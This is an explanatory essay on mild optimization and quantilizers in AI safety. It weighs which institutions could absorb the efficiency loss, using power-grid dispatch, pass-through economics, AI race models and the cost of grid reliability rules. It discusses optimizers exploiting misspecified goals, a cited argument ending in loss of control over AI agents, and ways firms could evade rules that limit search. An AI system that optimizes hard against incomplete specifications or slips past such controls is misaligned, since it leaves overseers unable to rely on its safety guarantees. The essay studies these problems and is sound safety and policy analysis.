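# Which institutions can absorb the efficiency losses of mild optimization

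## Mild optimization, verified AI and the question of who pays

Mild optimization, an idea from AI safety research, means choosing a good plan while deliberately limiting how hard an AI system searches for the best one. People never write down everything they care about, so a system that searches hard enough for the best plan by the written goals tends to find plans that look good only because those goals are incomplete. Limiting the search is meant to prevent this, but it gives up some performance. The efficiency loss is the gap, in extra cost or lost output, between the chosen plan and the best feasible one, and somebody has to bear it for as long as the system runs. A firm that bears it alone in a competitive market may lose its customers to a rival that doesn't. Grid operators, utilities and hospitals work under different pressures, so they may be better able to absorb the loss, meaning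 to bear it without going out of business or abandoning mild optimization.

### A power grid with a missing rule

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which they build from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs change the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification or gives an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, so it is only as good as that model and the specification.

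Power dispatch, which means deciding how much each power plant produces over the coming minutes or hours, is a hypothetical example of how the parts work together. Dalrymple and colleagues do name power grids as an application, though mainly with cyberattacks in mind. The world model holds the physics of the network, the limits of each plant and a forecast of demand. The specification requires that supply meets demand, that no line carries more than its rating, and that the grid keeps working if any one plant or line fails. An AI system proposes schedules, the verifier rejects those that break a rule, and the operator runs the cheapest one left.

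Now suppose nobody wrote down that six of the gas plants draw on the same pipeline. Gas from that pipeline is cheap, so the cheapest schedule relies on all six. Every line stays within its rating, the grid could survive the loss of any one plant, and the proof is correct. Then the pipeline loses pressure on a cold night, and all six plants stop at once.

The definition of guaranteed-safe AI is meant to exclude this. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all possible future effects that bear on the specification, and to err on the side of caution where it can. They also suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trusted backup ready to take over. These requirements are sensible, but someone still has to think of including the pipeline in the model, and if the monitor detects the problem only when the pressure drops, the backup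 will take over late.

Optimization makes the omission much worse. A human dispatcher choosing among ordinary schedules would occasionally rely on all six plants by accident. A cost minimizer does it whenever that saves any money, because the specification doesn't count the risk. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may need to be highly accurate if a system with strong planning abilities is going to optimize against it.

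*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) goes further and argues that a principled limit on optimization is necessary for general-purpose AI, because estimation error and misspecification each open a gap between what developers intend and what a model learns to pursue. The argument ends with loss of control over AI agents, which is not plausible for a dispatch program, but the part about the gap applies to dispatch with little change.

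A small calculation in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows why mild optimization can help and when it can't. The model has five possible outputs, each with a fixed probability, a true reward and a score on two imperfect proxies. With no optimization, the average true reward is 0.3085. Optimizing for the first proxy raises it to about 0.67, but optimizing harder brings it back down to about 0.40, which is still above the starting point. With the second proxy, the true reward falls as soon as optimization starts, so even mild optimization does worse than none. Because the five outputs are invented, the calculation can't establish how often either pattern occurs in practice, but it does show that mild optimization needs a proxy that works reasonably well among ordinary plans. Cost is probably such a proxy in dispatch, where most cheap schedules are cheap for legitimate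 reasons.

### The quantilizer and its bound

The obvious way to optimize mildly is satisficing, which means accepting any schedule within, say, 5% of the lowest cost. This permits mildness but doesn't enforce it, because a program that always returns the cheapest schedule also obeys the rule. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, proposed a stricter rule, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, written γ, over plans that people have some reason to trust, such as the schedules that experienced dispatchers tend to produce. It ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws one plan from it at random in proportion to γ.

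The bound takes two lines to derive. Within the top fraction, each plan's probability rises by a factor of 1/q, and outside it the probability drops to zero (a plan on the boundary falls in between). So if P(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks plan a,

P(a) ≤ γ(a) / q for every plan a.

Multiply both sides by any cost c(a) that is never negative, add up over all plans, and the result is

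E_P[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_γ[c].

In words, the expected value of any non-negative cost c is at most 1/q times its expected value under the base distribution. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that draws from the top 1% has at most 100 times. The bound holds even if nobody knows what c is, so it covers the pipeline as well as costs nobody has thought of. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

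To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the daily cost of schedules under the base distribution is spread evenly between $1.00 million and $1.20 million. The cheapest one in a thousand are the pipeline-heavy schedules, each with a hidden expected harm of $5 million.

| Rule | Average efficiency loss per day | Expected hidden harm per day | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the base distribution (q = 1) | $100,000 | $5,000 | $105,000 |
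| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | $1,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Full optimization | $0 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 |

Drawing from the top 10% does best with these numbers, but if the hidden harm were $50 million, plain imitation of the dispatchers would do best. Whatever the numbers, the two middle columns can affect different people. The grid operator sees the $10,000 every day, while the hidden harm falls mostly on households in a blackout that may not come for years.

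MIRI acknowledges that the method's safety depends on the base distribution, since a tenfold increase in risk may be tolerable if the original risk is small but not if it is large. MIRI also notes that the method works badly when ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad consequences, because the quantilizer can keep the base distribution's harms while losing the benefits that offset them.

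Repeated decisions are the weakness that matters most for a grid. Suppose an operator quantilizes two decisions separately with q = 0.1, and some harm arises only from the two choices together. The ceiling is then 10 × 10 = 100 times the base, and it grows tenfold with each further decision. An operator who decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so the bound on harms of this kind is worthless by midday. If the harms of separate decisions add up instead, the factor stays at 10. It also stays at 10 if the operator draws the whole day's schedule at once, which is one reason to apply the rule to day-ahead planning rather than to each adjustment.

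Someone also has to choose q. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes basing the choice on how reliable the estimate of the goal is when measured on ordinary cases, and allowing more optimization only as that reliability improves.

 The same essay admits that the lost capability "will be tempting to bypass", and that temptation is the economic problem in miniature.

*aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* describes an alternative to quantilizers that has no quantity to maximize and instead gives the system goals as constraints to meet. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly require safety specifications to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy one completely and gain nothing by optimizing it further. *A list of core AI safety problems* proposes specifying the absence of catastrophe and a handful of bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water, while leaving "value"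 unspecified. A dispatch system built this way would still have a cost to minimize within its verified limits, and researchers dispute whether that search needs to be weakened at all.

### Weakened search and safety margins

Grid operators, hospitals and banks have long accepted losses for the sake of safety, but nearly always by holding back capacity, such as reserve power, spare beds or extra capital. These safety margins are constraints, and the operator can still optimize as hard as it likes within them. Weakened search instead changes how the system chooses among the plans that satisfy the constraints, without changing the constraints themselves.

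Suppose the operator requires 1,000 megawatts of spare capacity to stand ready. The optimizer will choose the cheapest capacity, and if that is at the same six plants, a pipeline failure will remove the reserve along with the power it was supposed to replace. A margin like this protects well against dangers that resemble the one its designers had in mind, whereas a quantilizer's weaker protection also covers dangers that nobody listed.

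Most of the historical precedents are margins, such as spare hospital beds. Only solvers that stop early come close to weakened search. The software that schedules power plants, for example, usually stops once it has proved that its plan is close to optimal. Even then, the plan isn't sampled from a trusted base distribution, so quantilization's 1/q bound doesn't apply. These precedents are therefore poor evidence that mild optimization would prevent accidents. They are much better evidence about how institutions cover the expense, because a hospital that pays for an empty bed and a grid operator that pays for a slightly worse schedule both have to recover a cost that has no visible benefit on most days.

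### Four adopters

An independent system operator (ISO) is a regulated body that runs a power grid and its wholesale market without owning power plants. The comparison also includes utilities, hospitals and logistics firms.

| Adopter | Who owns it | Who pays it | Can customers leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | Usually a non-profit without shareholders | Market participants, through regulated fees | Rarely; a member utility may withdraw, a household can't |
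| Utility | Shareholders, a public authority or its own customers | Households and businesses, at prices that a regulator or public board approves | Mostly not, though some large users can generate their own power |
| Hospital | Government, a charity or shareholders | Public programmes, insurers and patients, often at prices fixed in advance | Sometimes for planned care, seldom in an emergency |
| Logistics firm | Shareholders or private owners | Shippers, at negotiated or tendered prices | Yes, often at the next contract |

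Of these institutions, only the ISO can take the loss with little effect on its own budget. If it picks a schedule that costs 1% more to run, electricity buyers pay the difference through the market. A utility that runs its own plants pays first and then asks its regulator for the money back. A hospital on fixed prices has to cover the extra cost itself until the payer raises the price. A logistics carrier that makes $4 of profit on every $100 of revenue loses about a quarter of that profit if its costs rise by 1%.

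Public buyers, safety regulators, standards bodies and insurers can require or reward mild optimization in systems that others run. Some can also bear part of the cost, as a public buyer does when it pays a higher price.

### Four tests for the evidence

Dalrymple and colleagues observe that any costly safety measure creates an incentive to disregard it. They hope verified AI will avoid this problem because developers can spread the cost of specifications and verification tools over many systems. That hope doesn't extend to mild optimization. Better tools may make a quantilizer cheaper to build, but the worse schedule costs money every day, so an adopter needs a steady source of income to cover the loss.

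Whether rivals can avoid the loss matters just as much. A logistics firm might recover a 1% cost increase quite easily if every carrier in its market faced the same increase, but hardly at all if it acted alone. Covering the whole market is difficult because a rule that binds domestic carriers may not bind a foreign one bidding for the same freight.

An outsider must also be able to check compliance, and this is clearly easier with margins. An inspector can count spare beds or measure reserve power. But a quantilizer may produce the same schedule as a full optimizer, so inspecting a single schedule reveals little about how the system found it. The proof certificates that Dalrymple and colleagues want regulators to audit would show that a schedule meets the specification, but a fully optimized schedule would meet it too. To check the search itself, an auditor would need the software, the base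 distribution and the record of random draws, or a long run of decisions to test statistically.

Finally, the rule has to survive political pressure. The extra cost shows up in bills and budgets, but nobody sees the accidents the rule prevents, so it looks more wasteful the longer there isn't an accident. Even a regulated monopoly that is protected from competitors may lose the practice if a governor wants lower electricity prices before an election or a health ministry needs to close a deficit.

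## Economic models of a cost that competitors can avoid

### A 2% cost on a 3% margin

A delivery company with revenue of 100 and costs of 97 makes a profit of 3. If mild optimization raises its costs by 2%, to 98.94, its profit falls to 1.06, a drop of about 65%. A company with the same revenue but costs of 80 would lose only 8% of its profit from a 2% rise.

The delivery company could try to recover the money by raising its prices 1.94%. Suppose it loses 10% of its volume for every 1% it adds to the price, and half of its costs, such as depots and leases, are fixed. It would then lose about 19% of its volume and make a loss of about 7. If all its costs fell in proportion to volume, it would still make a profit of about 2.4, so raising prices when competitors don't isn't always ruinous, but a company can't shed depots as quickly as it loses volume.

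If every rival faces the same cost increase, the market price rises too. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, work out how far. They analyse a tax on each unit sold, and a rule that adds the same cost to every delivery moves prices in the same way. Under perfect competition, where no firm is large enough to influence the price, the pass-through rate is

ρ = 1 / (1 + ε_D / ε_S).

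Here ε_D is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises 1%, and ε_S is the percentage by which firms expand supply when the price they receive rises 1%. Customers bear the share ρ of the cost and firms bear 1 − ρ. For a small firm that adopts alone, ρ is zero, because the firm loses all its customers if it charges more than the market price, which means the demand it faces is infinitely elastic.

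Market power changes how firms and buyers split the cost. Weyl and Fabinger measure market power with a number θ, which is 0 under perfect competition and 1 for a monopoly. They show that each unit of extra cost reduces the industry's profit by 1 − (1 − θ)ρ, where ρ is the rise in price per unit of extra cost. In the textbook case of n equal firms that each choose how much to supply, θ is 1/n. If demand is a straight line and each extra delivery costs the same to make, ρ is n/(n + 1), so the firms' profit falls by 2/(n + 1) of the cost.

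The table applies these formulas to the delivery company, with invented elasticities. The formulas are exact only for very small cost changes, so the profits are approximate.

| Who faces the extra cost | Pass-through | Share of the cost that comes out of profit | Profit, previously 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small firm alone | 0% | 100% | 1.06 |
| All firms, perfect competition, ε_D = 0.5 and ε_S = 4.5 | 90% | 10% | 2.81 |
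| All firms, perfect competition, ε_D = ε_S | 50% | 50% | 2.03 |
| Ten equal firms, straight-line demand | 91% | 18% | 2.65 |
| Unregulated monopoly, straight-line demand | 50% | 100% | 1.06 |

The monopoly in the last row loses the full cost, even though it can raise its price without losing customers to a rival. It had already chosen the most profitable price, so moving away from it brings no gain, and its customers pay more as well. A monopoly can usually absorb the loss because it starts with a profit much larger than 3. If the monopoly is regulated, its regulator can also set prices to cover the cost.

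The formulas apply to costs that grow with each delivery. The fixed costs of mild optimization, such as building the software or paying an auditor, don't change the most profitable price in the short run, so firms bear these costs until some firms leave the market.

### Races that reward cutting corners

Models of technology races predict how much safety rivals choose when safety slows them down. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0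 to everyone.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount δ raises its chance of winning by δ/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. The cut also adds a disaster risk of δ, which matters if the team wins, as it does with probability 1/n. The team stops cutting when the two effects balance:

s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1.

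With μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 in a two-team race and s = 0.2 in a five-team race, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If μ is at least e·n, every team chooses full safety, because a team gains too little by cutting corners. The danger generally increases when teams know more about capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so the danger is greatest when the race is close.

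Armstrong and colleagues let the best score win every time, which is a strong assumption. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace it, for two competing states, with a formula in which a lead improves the odds by an amount that depends on "decisiveness", m. If k is capability minus safety, state i beats state j with probability

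e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j)),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant. A lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, and over 99% of the time when m is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also correct the gloomy result about information: public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high, because states that discover they are far apart compete less.

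*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) adds a budget that each competitor splits between safety and performance. A large enough subsidy to one competitor can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, since the recipient can win and still afford safety. A small subsidy can do harm by bringing the competitors closer together. This suggests that paying a few carriers a token amount to optimize mildly could do harm too.

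Making safety cheaper may not help either. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a related model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe, in which companies respond to a safety breakthrough by building riskier and more capable systems, and competition can cancel the whole benefit. The exception is a company so close to the limit of performance that taking more risk would barely improve its systems.

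### From AI developers to firms that use AI

Most of these models describe a race for one enormous prize, in which a disaster hits everybody. Freight differs on both counts. A carrier that loses a tender can bid for another next month, so e is low, and the models then predict much more safety. A failed routing plan hurts mainly the carrier, its customers and people nearby, and rivals may even gain business.

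The Emery-Xu model's concept of decisiveness applies much better here. In a sealed tender that goes to the lowest bid, a 1% cost advantage can win the whole contract, which is close to the dangerous end of the model's range. Where shippers choose on reliability and past service, a 1% difference in cost matters less. So a carrier might keep mild optimization for its long-term customers and drop it for tendered work.

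*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) is more relevant to firms that use AI, because it models when competing firms deploy it. A first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments without running their own. Both could happen with route-planning software, but the model is about when to deploy, and firms still have to choose how hard the software searches after that.

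It is less clear which firms would cut corners first. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competing states, and in it a laggard with low capability uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Yet *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. An idealised game may not predict how freight companies behave, but the result fits the common worry that a firm close to failure may cut corners because it has little to lose.

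*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that the argument for a race to the bottom on safety assumes companies have already cut the spending that helps their competitive position even less. A carrier with idle vehicles or a wasteful depot could cut those first and keep mild optimization. In a market with 3% margins, there may be little such waste left to cut.

### How a uniform mandate fails

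A uniform mandate imposes the same cost on every competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs and compares such a mandate with restraint by one lab. If one lab adopts the slow pace that would be best for all three, the other two slow down only partly, and the risk of catastrophe falls 27% as much as it would if all three were required to keep that pace. Gan's inputs are illustrative, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the 27% isn't a forecast. More generally, restraint by one lab achieves less than a mandate because that lab can't control its rivals, who still gain by being early.

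The rule has to reach everyone, though. Return to the competitive market with 90% pass-through, and suppose that foreign or exempt carriers supply a share s of it. If their supply elasticity is ε_X, setting the change in supply equal to the change in demand gives

ρ = (1 − s)ε_S / [(1 − s)ε_S + s·ε_X + ε_D].

If the exempt carriers have a fifth of the market and the same supply elasticity as the others, pass-through drops from 90% to 72%. Per 100 of original revenue, a regulated carrier then makes a profit of about 2.46, while an exempt one makes about 4.40 because it gets the higher price without the cost. If the exempt carriers can expand more easily, with an elasticity of 20, pass-through is only 44%. Weyl and Fabinger also give formulas for outside supply entering a market, but Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2021), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, showed that these hold only for small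 amounts of entry starting from zero or for linear demand. The formulas are therefore a poor guide to the arrival of a large foreign fleet.

A difference of this size leads shippers to switch to exempt carriers, and a regulated carrier might subcontract its work to firms small enough to escape the rule, much as some lending has moved from banks to non-banks. Jensen and colleagues note that countries may also regulate too little in order to outcompete their rivals, and a port or freight hub could do the same.

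Lobbying can spoil the rule even if it has no gaps. With 90% pass-through, the market price rises by about 1.75, so a carrier whose own costs rise by only 1 gains 0.75 from the mandate. That carrier could easily be a large one, because it has years of human-made plans from which to build the trusted base distribution that a quantilizer needs, and a new competitor has none. The large carrier would benefit from supporting a strict rule, especially one written around its own software, so its support is weak evidence that the rule is useful.

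Firms can also obey the rule and make up for the loss elsewhere. In Gan's model, when the share of computing power that every lab must devote to safety rises from 5% to 25%, the labs raise the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a coordinated pace, the risk would be 4.1%. A carrier required to plan its routes mildly might likewise cut spare vehicles or the slack in its timetable. The rule would then have weakened the search for routes but also reduced an ordinary safety margin.

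### Enforcing a limit on search

A firm can still gain by cheating when the whole market is supposed to share the cost. If the mandate leaves honest carriers with a profit of 2.81, a carrier that secretly optimizes fully gets the higher market price, avoids the extra cost of 1.94 and makes 4.75. Gan notes the same problem among labs, where a lab that secretly advances still improves its odds when all the others comply. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when risk is high, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and that imperfect monitoring turns this into a war of attrition.

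The fine needed to deter cheating depends on how likely the regulator is to detect it. If a regulator has a 5% chance each year of catching a cheat, the fine must exceed 1.94/0.05, or about 39, to remove the gain. That is 13 years of the company's original profit, and the company would probably go bankrupt before paying it. With a 50% chance of detection, a fine of 4 is enough, but a regulator who inspects only the finished plans is unlikely to reach 50%.

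A compute cap would limit the processing that a program may use for each decision. An inspector can meter processing on known machines, but it is a poor measure of how thoroughly a program searches. A program may solve a small routing problem exactly in seconds and need hours to find even a decent plan for a large one. A tight cap could stop it from finding a safe plan at all. The company can also search in advance by training a model on millions of solved cases, and then have it propose near-optimal routes within the cap. Or it can buy finished plans from a supplier abroad. To cover these cases, the regulator would have to meter the training and the supplier as well.

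A minimum tolerance is simpler to write down. It would require the software to stop searching once it has proved that its plan is within, say, 1% of the best. Like satisficing, this still permits the best plan. A stricter version would require the chosen plan to cost at least 1% more than the optimum. The company would then have to find the optimum first, and it could inflate a few cost estimates to make its favourite plan appear 1% more expensive. Even honest compliance may achieve little, because the operator of the power grid with six plants on one pipeline could keep relying on all six and waste 1% somewhere else.

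Requiring a random choice among near-optimal plans comes closest to a quantilizer, and the easiest way to evade the rule is to draw again. A single draw from the top 10% can raise any plan's probability at most tenfold. A company that secretly draws ten times and keeps the plan it likes best can raise that limit to a hundredfold, the same as for a single draw from the top 1%. It could also fill the list with near-copies of one plan that differ only in a driver's lunch break, or overrule the draw and call it a manual correction.

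The regulator can make this harder by taking a sealed copy of the list before the draw and supplying the random number itself. It can also test a long run of decisions. If the draws are fair, about half of them should fall in the cheaper half of the list, and the chance of 20 in a row doing so is about one in a million. A company that cheats only on its most expensive days would be much harder to catch. Someone also still has to check that the list represents plans people had reason to trust, because a random draw doesn't ensure that.

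Audits of code and logs can cover more of the process. The auditor reruns the approved program with the recorded data and random number, and checks that it produces the plan the company used. This catches a substituted plan if an outsider sealed the logs at the time. The audit would still miss a second program that optimizes beforehand, for example by choosing which customers to serve or which depots to open, and leaves the approved program only a few plans to choose from.

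The choice of whom to audit also matters. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose technology and the specialists who adapt it, with a regulator setting a minimum level of safety investment. Planning software has the same division between suppliers and carriers. Inspecting a few suppliers costs less than inspecting thousands of carriers, but the carriers usually choose the data and settings, so a clean audit of a supplier would leave much of the search unchecked.

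The best of these methods is probably to combine a list sealed in advance, a random number from outside and a rerun by an auditor. This suits an organisation that makes one large plan a day, but for a carrier that changes its routes every few minutes, the inspection could cost more than the mild optimization.

### When firms would adopt it unprompted

Firms will adopt mild optimization without this enforcement if it prevents losses larger than its cost. It costs the delivery company 1.94 a year. If full optimization carries a 2% yearly chance of an accident that costs the company a year's revenue, and mild optimization removes that risk, the company saves an average of 2 a year, a net gain of 0.06.

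The true cost may also be lower than 1.94. If the cheapest plan looks cheap partly because the software underestimates delays, some of its predicted savings will not appear, and a plan that looks slightly more expensive may cost no more in practice. A carrier can check this by comparing predicted costs with actual ones, without any theory of AI safety.

The race models support this argument up to a point. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose full safety when cutting corners gives them little advantage. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the cost of safety may disappear where buyers insist on it, and give self-driving cars as an example. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that share a risk of disaster. Racing is the stable outcome when that risk is low, and mutual restraint is stable when it is high. At intermediate risk both are stable, so the firms might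 race even though restraint would also have been stable. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is less encouraging, because in its model firms in a large enough market race even when the prize has negative expected value.

For a logistics firm, the argument works best when the firm suffers most of the damage, such as late deliveries or spoiled goods. If it suffers only a tenth, and liability law doesn't make it pay the rest, mild optimization must prevent total losses of more than 19.4 a year for the firm to gain. If it prevents between 1.94 and 19.4, the public would benefit but the firm wouldn't, so a mandate has a purpose in that range.

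Rare accidents are a problem even when the firm suffers all the damage. With a 2% yearly risk, a carrier that optimizes fully has an 82% chance of going ten years without an accident. In each of those years it makes 3 while its careful rival makes 1.06, so the rival could be right about the risk and still run out of money first.

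## Engineering calculations of the cost of power reliability rules

Engineers can calculate what a safety margin costs a power grid by solving the same dispatch problem with and without the margin. The benefit is harder to estimate because it depends on how often equipment fails and on the value of lost load, the damage customers suffer for each megawatt-hour they want but don't get.

### The N-1 criterion step by step

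The N-1 criterion requires a grid with N components to keep working after it loses any one of them. Most power systems worldwide follow this criterion, according to *Lecture Notes on Optimal Power Flow (OPF)* (2018).

The operator begins with a contingency list, a list of failures to prepare for, such as the loss of a particular line, transformer or power station. If a single fault would disconnect several components, they count as one item. For each item, software removes the failed equipment from a model of the network and calculates where the power would flow. Power spreads over the remaining lines, so losing one line can overload another far away. If a failure would cause an overload, the operator changes the dispatch before anything fails, usually by running a cheap distant plant less and an expensive local one more.

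The same dispatch has to work for every case on the list, even though the flows differ in each, as the formulation in *AT-SKM-Net* (2026) shows. The number of checks grows quickly with the size of the grid. A grid with 1,000 lines has 999,000 pairs of a failed line and a surviving one, so *Towards Stochastic (N-1)-Secure Redispatch* (2025) ranks failures by severity and handles the worst first.

Under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), a grid can be in an "alert state" even when all its equipment is working, if one failure on the contingency list would breach its operating limits. According to the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*, after a real failure the operator has to make the reduced grid N-1 secure again as soon as reasonably practicable.

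### Two lines into a city

Suppose a city needs 200 megawatts (MW). Two lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, can bring in power at $20/MWh, and plants in the city can produce it at $50. Without N-1, the operator imports everything, and an hour's supply costs 200 × $20 = $4,000. But if one line failed, the other would have to carry twice its limit. N-1 therefore restricts imports to 100 MW and the city's plants produce the rest:

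100 × $20 + 100 × $50 = $7,000.

The efficiency loss is $3,000 an hour. Suppose that without the rule, a line failure would cut off 100 MWh that customers value at $10,000 per MWh, a loss of $1 million. The rule breaks even if the probability of a failure is $3,000 / $1,000,000, or 0.3% an hour.

That is a lot of failures, about 26 a year if the probability is the same in every hour. If a line failed only once a year, customers would have to value each MWh at about $263,000 to justify paying the $3,000 all year round.

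Some of the example's omissions favour the rule, and others count against it. Many lines can exceed their normal limit for a few minutes, which might give the city's plants time to start. But the overloaded second line might also disconnect and black out the whole city, or start a cascade across the region. The rule also costs nothing when demand is below 100 MW. The example assumes that outages last an hour, that weather doesn't affect the risk, and that all customers place the same value on power.

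Buyers' bills can rise by more than the extra $3,000 in generation costs. In many wholesale markets, the price at each location is the cost of supplying one more MWh there. *Risk-Sensitive Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2025) derives this price from the dispatch problem. Under N-1, the price in the city is $50, so buyers pay $10,000 for the hour. Without the rule, and with demand just under 200 MW, the price would be $20 and they would pay about $4,000. Half of the $6,000 difference covers the more expensive generation, and the other half is congestion revenue, which usually goes to the holders of rights over the lines.

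### Estimates from larger grids

N-1 raises the cost by 75% in the example, but the figure is probably much lower in a grid with many alternative routes. *Conformal Margins for Electrical Transmission Capacity Under Fixed Balancing Policies* (2026) tested a related margin, which holds back some line capacity to allow for forecast errors. The margin raised operating costs in a test system by 1.46% on average and 7.79% at most, and kept every line within its limit in 131 of 132 trials. These figures don't estimate the cost of N-1 itself. There may also be a cheaper way to get the same protection, because the method minimized changes to the original schedule rather than cost.

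Preparing for two failures at once can cost far more than preparing for one. *Ancillary services in Great Britain during the COVID-19 lockdown* (2021) modelled a grid whose largest single loss would be 1.8 gigawatts (GW), from the Hinkley Point C nuclear station. Adding the simultaneous loss of half an undersea cable link raised this to 2.8 GW and increased the cost of the services that keep the grid stable more than sixfold, even with 1.5 GW of fast-acting response available. This was a practical question because a double failure had caused Britain's blackout of 9 August 2019.

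The six gas plants that share a pipeline pose the same problem. Once somebody notices the pipeline, the operator can add it to the contingency list, but must then hold enough reserve to replace all six plants. If each produces 300 MW, the largest loss on the list rises from 300 MW to 1,800 MW. So an operator under pressure to cut costs has a reason to keep the list short.

### Reserves and one day in ten years

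Operating reserves are capacity kept free to raise output within seconds or minutes. Operators generally size the fastest reserves to cover the worst credible single failure, as *Who should pay for frequency-containment ancillary services* (2023) describes. In the dispatch formulation of *RTO Frequency Regulation Market Clearing Formulations and the Effect of Opportunity Costs* (2020), a plant's output and reserve together can't exceed its capacity, and total reserves must meet a set minimum. If a plant that generates at $20 per MWh holds back 50 MW and a plant that generates at $50 per MWh supplies that power instead, the reserve costs $1,500 an hour, even if operators never use it.

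Texas also prices reserves. The consultancy Brattle (2018) gives the price as the value of lost load multiplied by the probability of losing load. If lost load is valued at $5,000/MWh and the probability is 2%, the price is $100/MWh. The price rises as reserves run down.

Reserves only work if there are enough plants, so planners also apply a long-term standard, usually one day in ten years. This allows one day with a shortage, however brief, in every ten simulated years of weather, demand and plant failures (Stenclik 2024, *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition*). The origin of the number is unclear. In 1950, Calabrese, an engineer at the New York utility Consolidated Edison, suggested a standard equivalent to roughly one day in 5.6 years, or one in 50 if the utility could first reduce the voltage. He wanted planners to set the actual figure based on local conditions.

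Carden, Wintermantel and Pfeifenberger (2011), in *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning*, found no justification for the standard in the literature except that customers were used to about that level of reliability. Planners also disagree on what it means. Some allow one shortage event in ten years, while others allow 24 hours of shortage in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year. On a simulated system with a peak demand of 36,000 MW, the first reading required capacity 14.5% above peak demand and the second 10%. The difference is about 1,620 MW, which would cost $162 million a year at $100 per kilowatt. The average customer would lose about one minute of supply a year under the first reading and seven under the second, compared with about 150 minutes from faults in local distribution networks.

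A simple formula connects such a standard to the value of lost load. One extra MW of capacity supplies one more MWh in each hour of shortage, so it is worth building as long as

hours of shortage per year × value of lost load > yearly cost of 1 MW.

European Union countries and the UK use this break-even point to set their standards. Working backwards from an existing standard gives the value of lost load that would justify it. The table gives this value for both readings of the one-day-in-ten-years standard. It also includes a UK calculation that Stenclik reproduces, and the assumptions that ERCOT (2023), the main Texas grid operator, used in a study of its own standard.

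| Standard or study | Yearly cost of 1 MW | Hours of shortage a year | Value of lost load per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day in ten years, read as 24 hours | $100,000 | 2.4 | $42,000 (implied) |
| One day in ten years, read as one event | $100,000 | 0.3 | $333,000 (implied) |
| UK government, central case, 2013 | £47,000 (implied) | 2.78 | £17,000 |
| ERCOT's assumptions | $119,000 | 23.8 (implied) | $5,000 |

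The first two implied values are very high. *Reliability and Economics* (Pfeifenberger, 2011) reports that a 2006 study for the grid operator MISO put the value for households at $1,500 to $3,000.

Carden and colleagues object to judging the standard by blackouts alone, because spare plants also save operators from buying emergency power at extreme prices. In the California energy crisis of 2000–2001, power cuts deprived customers of about 8,000 MWh, a loss of $80 million at $10,000 per MWh, while estimates of the crisis's total cost reached $50 billion. When Carden and colleagues included emergency purchases in their simulation, the cheapest reserve margin rose from 9% to 12%. This makes the standard look much less wasteful, though the stricter reading of it still requires more than 12%. The extra margin may be worth its cost to customers who want insurance against a very expensive year.

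The history is fairly encouraging for mild optimization. Electricity customers have paid for a reserve margin for decades even though nobody could show that it was the right size. They may have accepted it partly because they never saw it as a separate charge.

### From voluntary standards to fines

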